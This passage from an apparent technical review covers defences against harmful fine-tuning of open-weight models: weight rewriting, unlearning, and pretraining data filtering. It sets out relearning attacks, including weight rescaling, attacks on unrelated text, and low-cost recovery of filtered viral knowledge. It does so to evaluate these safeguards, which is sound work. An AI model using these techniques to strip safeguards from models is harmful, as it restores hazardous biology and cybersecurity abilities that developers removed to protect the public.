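The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the work an attacker must do. An attacker may have an easier option, and function-preserving changes can also speed up attacks on models without this defense. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance*, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to lose its ability at one task. In a single comparison, relearning the task took 280 steps, or 25 after they rescaled the attention matrices. The same rescaling also changes how filtered models compare with unfiltered ones. A guarantee of slow training therefore has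 to cover both the released weights and any faster-training version that an attacker can easily produce from them.

### Accidents and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to break the defence, and security, where someone is. They claim SpecDef is useful only for safety. It could keep a company from accidentally removing a model's refusals, or stop reinforcement learning from teaching the model to exploit flaws in its reward. For security, they expect it to deter people with little skill or computing power but not a state developing weapons.

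A separate team, Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026), reached similar results with a DNA model. In *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*, they applied spectral deformation to Evo 1, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. After ordinary full fine-tuning on viral data, the locked model did worse on two of three virus-related tasks than it had at release, and LoRA brought no improvement. An attacker who knew about the lock restored the model's ability to predict whether a virus causes disease, but needed more computation to do so.

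SpecDef also blocks harmless training, which is a serious drawback even when it is used only to protect against accidents. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) presented an early version as a lock on training for any task. If a law firm fine-tuned a locked model on its contracts, the model would keep its refusals but would not learn the contracts.

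One conceivable remedy is a key that lets authorised users reverse the rewriting. Choi's *Secret Coordinates*, a student project at MIT, studies a version in which the developer applies a secret rotation to the model's internal features. Without the key, a user can no longer adjust individual features by scaling them one at a time. In a two-layer linear model with $d$ features, such edits capture on average $2/(d+2)$ of the intended change, excluding any uniform rescaling, or about 0.05% for 4,096 features. But a keyed rotation does little against LoRA, the most common form of fine-tuning, because rotating an update does not change its rank, so LoRA can still represent the same changes.

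### Raising curvature only for harmful data

The other remedy is to slow training on harmful data without affecting other training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this for linear models and tests it on deep networks. *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, July 2026) addresses the problem for open-weight models, with guarantees that depend on assumptions about the attack.

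Nguyen and colleagues extended the idea to large language models in November 2026 with BECON, which retrains the model and so does not preserve its outputs exactly. One part of the training objective increases the condition number on harmful data. Computing the Hessian of a large model is impractical, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and computes the average gradient of each. It uses the longest and shortest of these gradients in place of the largest and smallest curvature. The other part of the objective flattens the loss on harmful data around the released weights, with a penalty like Booster's.

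Flattening reduced harmful answers more than increasing the condition number did. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, 23.9% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful. Increasing the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. This supports their argument that curvature is not enough by itself.

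They also tested BECON against an attacker who trains only on harmful data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON gave the best protection for ten passes, but after 100 passes the three defences were almost equally bad. A larger step size also weakened BECON. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it", and they cite the limit theorem as a likely reason why the defences' results converge. The theorem does not strictly apply, because none of the three defences consists only of rewriting the weights.

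BECON is more practical than SpecDef for people who want to adapt a model. Compared with an undefended model after the same harmless fine-tuning, a model with BECON was about as accurate on one text-classification task, four points more accurate on another and two points less accurate on school mathematics. Before any fine-tuning, BECON reduced accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%.

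### Defences that the theorem leaves open

The limit theorem does not cover methods that increase the resources needed for each training step rather than the number of steps. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) replaces some of the blocks in each layer with deep stacks of thin matrices trained to imitate the originals. Training has to store intermediate results for every level of a stack, so its memory use grows with depth, while running the model slows down much less. The paper reports that the defence withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

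Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at tools from conventional computer security, such as hardware that checks which software is running, or encryption that lets a user compute a model's outputs without seeing its weights. These would avoid the theorem by restricting what a downloader can do with the weights. A model protected this way would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

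## Unlearning hazardous knowledge after training

Unlearning tries to remove a model's dangerous knowledge, so that even an attacker who can train the model freely has to supply that knowledge again. Methods that rewrite the weights to slow fine-tuning leave the knowledge in place.

### Deleting records and deleting abilities

Researchers use "unlearning" for two aims. One is to undo the influence of particular training records, for example when someone asks a company to delete her data. The other is to remove an ability, such as knowing how to make a virus more dangerous, regardless of which records the model learned it from.

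The first aim has an exact definition. Let $D_F$ be the records to forget (the *forget set*) and $D_R$ the rest of the training data (the *retain set*). Perfect unlearning would produce the weights that training on $D_R$ alone would have given. Retraining from scratch achieves this but takes too much compute to repeat for every request, so researchers look for approximations that need less. On small models, they can compare an approximation with a retrained model. In TOFU, a common benchmark, researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about invented authors, make it unlearn some of the authors, and compare it with a model that was never trained on those authors.

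Dangerous abilities have no such reference model. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to separate permissible biology from the knowledge needed for a bioweapon, or to find every training example that contributed to that knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the second aim, which it calls *output suppression*, as making the model unlikely to produce the hazardous text while changing its other answers as little as possible. A model can meet this aim completely and still have the knowledge in its weights.

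### Gradient difference, NPO and RMU

Most methods minimise a sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta; D_F) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta; D_R),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between forgetting and normal behaviour. For hazardous biology, $D_F$ usually consists of specialist papers and $D_R$ of general text, such as Wikipedia articles.

*Gradient difference* reverses ordinary training on the forget set and continues it on the retain set:

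$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D_F}[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)].$$

The first term has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Training can keep lowering this term, and damaging the rest of the model, long after the hazardous text has become unlikely.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) puts a floor under the forget loss by comparing the model with its original weights $\theta_0$:

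$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}.$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $\log p_\theta$ is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r = 1$ and NPO pushes the probability down as hard as gradient difference does. With $\beta = 1$, the push falls to 2% of its initial strength once the text is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start.

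*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, changes the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the state after one chosen layer, $u$ a fixed random direction and $c$ a constant. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

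In an RMU model, the later layers receive much the same random vector for hazardous text, whatever its topic, and nearly the original state for other text. McKinney and colleagues found that an RMU model wrote gibberish in response to a small set of requests, mostly about viruses, hacking or computer security.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied all three objectives to Zephyr-7B in *Spectral Unlearning*. A good method should hardly change the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam like MMLU-Pro.

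| Objective | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| Gradient difference | 29.2% | 45.3% |
| NPO | 51.2% | 54.2% |
| RMU | 30.8% | 53.9% |

Careful tuning can give better results. In McKinney and colleagues' tests, the RMU model that the method's inventors released scored 30.4% on WMDP-Bio and lost only about one point on MMLU.

### Relearning without the forgotten text

The most direct relearning attack trains on the hazardous text itself, but attackers often don't need that text. McKinney and colleagues attacked three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, one made with RMU, one with their own method, and one with ELM, which trains a model to answer hazardous questions with harmless, coherent text. Each attack used 200 steps of full fine-tuning with eight passages per step, and nearly all of the WMDP-Bio performance came back. Training on Wikipedia articles alone returned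 the RMU and ELM models to their original scores, and 1,600 passages of general text are unlikely to have taught them specialist virology.

Siddiqui and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers, where they could retrain from scratch for comparison. They trained a small network on photographs of ten kinds of object, then made it unlearn some unusual aeroplane pictures. Its accuracy on those pictures dropped to around 50%. A network retrained from scratch without them also scored 50%, because it recognised some from what it knew of other aeroplanes, so by this measure the unlearning was perfect. But after further training on only the retained pictures, the first network's accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's stayed at 50%. Many unlearning methods failed in this way. The backdoor triggers that had faded from Ngo and colleagues' image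 classifiers also came back when training resumed on the original pictures.

Fine-tuning on one subject can even restore unlearned knowledge of another. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that in models that had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity, fine-tuning on text from WMDP's biology part restored knowledge of cybersecurity, and fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored knowledge of biology.

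### Training on some facts and testing others

If an unlearned model scores 25% on hazardous biology and an attacker raises this to 60% by training it on text that contains the answers, the model may have kept the knowledge all along or just learned it from that text. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model in this way.

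In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates the two explanations. They split a set of facts that cannot be inferred from one another into two parts, $T$ and $V$. After the model unlearned both parts, the attacker fine-tuned it on $T$ and tested it on $V$. One dataset contained twentieth-century events and their years. Training a model on the year the Titanic sank gives it no information about the year of the first Moon landing, so if it can then give the year of the landing, that year was still in its weights after unlearning.

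Recovery of facts that were absent from the attack data is therefore much stronger evidence of suppression than recovery of facts the attacker supplied. Fine-tuning on $T$ gets the model to try to answer such questions again, but it cannot provide the answers in $V$. To allow for whatever else the fine-tuning does, Deeb and Roger compare the result with the original model after the same training:

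$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

In their main result, the attack recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning. This result was for knowledge from pretraining, and the unlearning methods included RMU and gradient difference. The facts still came back when the unlearning was made so strong that it ruined the model's ordinary abilities and left it guessing on the retain questions, so the retain loss was not what had kept the facts from being erased.

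A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence that the facts are gone, because a better attack might still find them. Fast recovery alone is little proof that the facts remained, because training can also quickly restore knowledge that was absent. Rosati and colleagues construct examples in which one training step is enough. Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate a recovery. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, only 40–47% of the recovered WMDP answers seemed genuine when read. The others came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text.

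In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same distinction inside the models. They estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer, before and after unlearning. Erasing a fact should weaken the neurons that support it. With most methods, those neurons kept more of their influence than expected, and the larger change came from other neurons that began to lower the answer's probability. Later training can easily disturb these new inhibitors. Yang and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter Llama forget facts about celebrities, then trained it on a tenth of them. It answered 53% of the remaining questions correctly when RMU had been used for unlearning, and 18% when NPO had been used. Guessing would score about a third, so only the RMU result shows recovery.

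One proposed remedy, SSIUU, penalises the creation of inhibitors during unlearning. With SSIUU, accuracy after the same attack was 15%. Another possible remedy is to distil the unlearned model into a fresh network, which would learn only the behaviour that the unlearned model still shows.

### How many steps relearning takes

In the paper that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues compared nine earlier methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After unlearning, the models scored between 20% and 34% on WMDP-Bio. The researchers fine-tuned each one at five step sizes and recorded how many steps it took to pass 60%. The table shows averages over three runs for six of the methods. If a model did not pass 60%, the table shows its score after 510 steps.

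| Method | Score before attack | Step size $3\times10^{-5}$ | Step size $10^{-5}$ | Step size $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 10 steps | 20 steps | 93 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20 steps | 23 steps | 120 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 steps | 30 steps | 56% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 46 steps | 40 steps | 51% |
| Sharpness-aware NPO | 27.5% | 63 steps | 43 steps | 46% |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 50 steps | 70 steps | 44% |
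| TAR | 29.0% | 66 steps | 66 steps | 31% |

At the three largest step sizes, all nine methods failed within 20 to 90 steps on average. At the smallest, seven of the nine were still below 60% after 510 steps, and TAR had barely changed. But an attacker can choose the step size. Even with small steps, ELM took only slightly longer than the model that had unlearned nothing.

The model without unlearning started at 48% and also rose above 60%, so the attack gave even the original model new knowledge or practice with the test. The table therefore measures how quickly an attacker gets a capable model, not how much each method had hidden. It does allow a rough estimate of the cost ratio $\rho$ defined for simulated-attack defences. The quickest attack took 10 steps on the original model and 20 to 66 on the unlearned ones, a ratio of between 2 and 7 if only training steps count.

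Sharpness-aware NPO is a robust-basin defence. Its inventors reported that it was as robust as TAR and used a fraction of the computation, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). But in Rosati and colleagues' test, it lasted only slightly longer than plain NPO.

A model may resist relearning only because unlearning damaged its general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same relearning attack to many unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. RMU models regained an average of 27 percentage points across biology and cybersecurity. Some other models regained little, but their general behaviour had collapsed before the attack.

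### Forgetting along minor directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for this fragility. They collected Llama-3.1-8B's internal states on hazardous text and ranked directions by how much the states varied along them. A few directions, the *dominant components*, accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning had mainly moved the states along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the *minor components*, where the states varied less, were more likely to last.

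In a simplified linear model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attack of $t$ steps reverses:

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose an attack is long enough to reverse 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. By the same formula, an attack a hundred times as long would reverse 95% there too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the training signals along minor directions cancel out across examples, so that even a very long attack could not reliably rebuild them.

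Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average state and the dominant directions before computing the forget loss, so unlearning can use only the remaining directions. It was tested with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which trains the model on 80% of the forgotten questions and tests it on the other 20%. The original model scored 64.0% on these WMDP-Bio questions. MLP Breaking, the other basic method in the table, turns the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers away from their original direction.

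| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The model in the last row scores close to what guessing would give, and it lost less than a point on MMLU. On cybersecurity, the same combination's score rose from 25.9% to 31.6%. Most of the gain came from CIR, a 2025 method that removes the dominant directions from the gradients instead of the loss. MCU added little on its own. Since the two methods use the same idea, the results still support Xiao and colleagues' explanation.

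This is the best result against relearning among the 2026 methods described here, but the attack tested only whether the model still held hidden facts. The researchers scored the model on 20% of the facts, which the attack did not include. Someone with text covering those facts could still teach them to the model, as they could to a model that had never known them.

### Larger changes and better-placed ones

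Choi and colleagues keep the existing objectives and change the optimiser. If the gradient for a weight matrix is $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, their *spectral update* moves the matrix in the direction $-UV^\top$, which gives all the gradient's main directions equal size. They approximate this update because computing it exactly is too slow for a large model. With the gradient difference objective on Zephyr-7B, the method reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 27.9%. MMLU accuracy was 50.8%, about five points higher than with the usual optimiser.

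Choi and colleagues' relearning test was mild. Small Llama models unlearned a tenth of TOFU's invented authors, and the attack then retrained them on a random tenth of that material. With each of the three objectives, the forgotten answers were harder to extract after the attack if the model had unlearned by spectral updates. Choi and colleagues suggest that these updates move the internal states further from the original, so relearning has to move them further back. The results don't show whether hazardous biology would stay forgotten under a stronger attack. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) takes the opposite approach and finds that cruder optimisers, which estimate the gradient from the loss alone, can also make unlearning more resilient.

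Siddiqui and colleagues found that, in their image classifiers, the methods that best resisted relearning left the weights furthest from their original values. They therefore added terms to the objective that push the weights away from those values, and the resulting models resisted relearning much better than those trained with earlier methods. TAR, which they adapted to the same classifiers, added no resistance. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes a related approach, repeatedly blending the weights with random ones.

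In language models, how far unlearning moved the weights was a poor guide to how much knowledge an attack could recover. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) note in *Distance Is Not Enough* that random damage also moves the weights a long way. They instead scored each change by whether it fell on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned Llama models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge recovered, compared with −0.36 for distance.

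Training on retained text leaves these weights almost unchanged because that text barely activates their inputs. A secret trigger survives ordinary fine-tuning for the same reason. Chen and colleagues used this in a method that sets the most suitable weights to zero. On the cybersecurity questions, pruning cut Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and an attack that used only retained text left it at 41.7%. The same attack raised the score of a version unlearned with RMU from 47.9% to 55.2%. But the pruned model had kept more than half of its original margin over guessing, and its MMLU score had fallen from 78.8% to 66.8%. As with triggers, the protection should weaken once the attacker has some of the forgotten text, because that text activates the same inputs again.

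### An update that a developer can reapply

McKinney and colleagues' own method, K-FADE, aims for precision and makes no claim to resist attackers. It takes a few large steps of the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G^{-1}\nabla \mathcal{L}_F(\theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_F$ rises as the hazardous text becomes less likely, and the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ measures how much a small change in the weights alters the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step in directions that would disturb ordinary answers and lengthens it in the others. Four such steps for biology and four for cybersecurity lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same score as with RMU and ELM. On 30,000 ordinary instructions, K-FADE changed the model's output probabilities about 45% less than RMU did.

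None of the three methods was robust in the 200-step attacks. K-FADE held up best against training on Wikipedia, but it also failed when the attack used biology papers.

McKinney and colleagues then tried adding the original unlearning change to the weights a second time:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{fine\text{-}tuned}} + (\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}} - \theta_{\mathrm{original}}).$$

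This lowered the WMDP-Bio score again, even in models that an attacker had trained on hazardous papers, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. It takes one addition per weight and no training. Like the penalty that protects the first few tokens of a refusal, it helps only if the company that wants the safeguard also controls the fine-tuning.

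## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning usually brings back the hazardous knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. A developer can instead remove the relevant documents before training, so that the model never learns from them. The main test of this approach in language models is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues.

### A blocklist and a classifier

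O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. They had a language model extract technical terms from the hazardous papers in WMDP's biology collection, and kept 6,178 terms that are much rarer in general biology. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. The researchers ran the rest through a small text classifier they had trained to recognise hazardous biology, and removed the documents it flagged. The whole procedure took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

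On a test set of scientific and web documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

The researchers used two versions of the filter for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The "strong" filter used the blocklist alone and removed every document it flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but added the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions that are hard to guess from the options, on the WMDP-Bio version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on MMLU.

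| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options visible | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They did better when the options were shown, possibly because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

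### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The filtered models also resisted relearning for much longer than models that had undergone unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on WMDP's hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They report that the models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

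Harmless fine-tuning did not weaken the protection either, since training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores unchanged. The same training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a finished model so that its internal states on hazardous text point away from their original directions. We would expect this difference if the filtered models had no hazardous knowledge to recover.

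O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle in itself. They expect the data to be harder to get than the computing power. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise. For someone who already has the data, the attack is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of undoing the filter at less than $100.

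### Hazardous information in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such passages by itself, although a person could use the same search tool without the model.

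Circuit breaking helped here, because it disrupts how the model processes hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking often failed to answer even when given the abstract. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers and then supplied the abstracts.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, but learns specialist biology from a small number of documents that a filter can find. They also trained filtered models on documents containing false biology in an attempt to suppress hazardous knowledge further,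 but this often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

### The rescaling challenge

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues argued that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* might come from how the weights were parameterized rather than from the missing knowledge. They multiplied the query matrix $W_Q$ in each attention layer by a number $\alpha$ and divided the key matrix $W_K$ by the same number, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. With $\alpha = 8$, this has the same effect in plain gradient descent as making the step size 64 times smaller for $W_Q$ and 64 times larger for $W_K$.

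They trained all the weights of the unfiltered and strong-filter models on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, in 293 steps of four questions each, and kept another 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the step counts, which are medians.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Steps to first reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, test questions |
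|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the hazardous papers. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier results "are simply artifacts of the parameterization".

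### How far the challenge reaches

The experiment shows that slow relearning is weak evidence of missing knowledge, since a rewriting that removes no knowledge can also slow relearning. It also shows that an attacker can speed up relearning with almost no effort. It doesn't rule out that filtering adds some resistance.

The main problem is that only the filtered model got a rescaling that sped up the attack. The researchers ran four combinations of model and $\alpha$, and the only rescaling they applied to the unfiltered model slowed the attack down. A fair measure of what filtering adds would compare the fastest attack on each model, as the cost ratio $\rho$ does for simulated-attack defences. If some value of $\alpha$ also speeds up the attack on the unfiltered model, the gap between the two models could reappear. The slowed unfiltered model has little bearing on this, because a real attacker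 would reverse the rescaling.

On the test questions, the gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only 100 questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points, and averaging over three runs doesn't remove it because every run used the same questions. The remaining gap could be due to chance.

Rosati and colleagues trained and tested on all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, including the 405 that O'Brien and colleagues left out of their main multiple-choice test as too easy to guess. The models could therefore have learned shortcuts along with the biology. Before any attack, the strong-filter model scored 49% on those 405 questions and the unfiltered model 73%. Closing that gap alone would raise the filtered model's overall score by nearly 8 points, from 40% to about 48%. The rescaled model reached 54%, so shortcuts might explain about half of its improvement.

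Even so, 54% is slightly more than the unfiltered model's 53% on the full benchmark before any fine-tuning. By the usual standard, which is to match the unfiltered model as released, fine-tuning on fewer than 1,200 questions undid the filter. This makes the challenge hard to dismiss, but the attack was very different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It used plain gradient descent at one step size on exam questions, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested up to 10,000 steps on scientific papers. Rosati and colleagues note that their formula for the effect of rescaling applies to plain gradient descent and that other optimisers need separate analysis. They are also more cautious in their discussion than in their introduction, and accept that filtering can still slow an attack.

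Other work from October and November 2026 does not settle the dispute. Maiwald and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning and think attacks that need less compute, including direct edits to the weights, are plausible. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) let the attacker choose the best step size for each model. That is fairer than using one step size for all models, but a single step size cannot make the key matrix change faster and the query matrix change more slowly, as rescaling does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still rates filtering among the most durable defences available. Settling the dispute would require trying many values of $\alpha$ and many step sizes on both models, training the models on papers, and testing them on questions without shortcuts.

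### Why missing information cannot guarantee slow relearning

Rosati and colleagues also prove a theorem that does not depend on the experiment. It rules out any useful guarantee that relies on mutual information alone, such as "this model contains no information about the hazardous data, so any attack needs at least $B$ steps".

Let $\mathcal{D}_H$ be a randomly drawn set of hazardous documents and $\Theta$ the trained weights. If the filter removes all of $\mathcal{D}_H$ and the other training data is independent of it, then the mutual information $I(\mathcal{D}_H;\Theta)$ is 0. Rescaling the weights doesn't change this value, but it can change how fast the model learns. A guaranteed minimum number of fine-tuning steps based only on mutual information therefore can't exceed the number that the fastest-learning rescaled version needs.

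A model with a single weight $a$ shows how few steps that can be. The input $X$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct answer $Y$ equals $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, whose gradient at $a=0$ is $-1$. One step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, after which the model is always right. So a lower bound on the number of steps that holds for every model whose output contains no information about the answer can be at most one.

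This is an extreme case, because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. A language model that has never read about a virus has more to learn before it can answer questions about it. But a filtered model still learns general biology from permitted text, and this may help it learn the missing facts quickly, even though its weights contain no trace of the removed documents.

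The converse is also false, because a model can contain all the information about a fact and still take as long to relearn it as a model that never saw it would take to learn it. Suppose a model is a single number $\theta$ that starts at 0 and trains on ten examples with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$. Nine are harmless and have the label 0. The tenth is the hazardous fact, whose label $Y$ is $1$ or $-1$. With a step size of 0.5, each harmless example halves $\theta$, and the hazardous one moves it halfway towards $Y$.

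The final weight is $0.5Y$ if the fact comes last, but only about $0.001Y$ if it comes first, because the nine harmless examples that follow shrink it. In both cases the sign of $\theta$ gives $Y$ exactly, so the weight contains the same one bit of information. An attacker then fine-tunes on the fact with a step size of 0.1, which reduces the distance between $\theta$ and $Y$ by 10% at each step, until that distance is at most 0.1.

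| When the model learned the fact | Final weight | Information about $Y$ | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of ten examples | $0.5\,Y$ | 1 bit | 16 |
| First of ten examples | $0.001\,Y$ | 1 bit | 22 |
| Never | 0 | None | 22 |

Relearning a fact from the start of training takes as many steps as learning a new one. Rosati and colleagues likewise found that recovery in a real language model with 160 million parameters tended to be faster when the target data came later in training.

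### Filtering single words and larger models

When a web page contains one hazardous paragraph, a document filter must either discard the whole page or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained a classifier to mark medical tokens. In their most effective version, a placeholder replaces each marked token, and the model isn't trained to predict that position. When both methods removed the same amount of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the model's predictions of biology text than document filtering did.

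The effect of filtering grew with model size, in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The largest models with token filtering also scored close to chance on two medical exams. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a study by Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

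It is less clear whether resistance to fine-tuning also grows with model size. In Rathi and Radford's tests, larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to match the unfiltered baseline. Filtering was still harder to undo than unlearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many as RMU.

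Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in models that predict protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the omitted proteins. Larger models learned faster during fine-tuning, but they had lost more from filtering, so they needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover. The researchers had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens.

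Full recovery of the 3-billion-parameter model still took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. Most of the viral sequences are public, so an attacker could easily find the data. A shortage of data might protect a filtered language model, but it offers little protection here. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data or the models as well.

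### Training against the removed documents

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, trains on filtered text, but after every 50 steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent often damages a finished model's other abilities, but during pretraining the ordinary steps in between can repair much of that damage.

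Researchers measured how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker must train a filtered model on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

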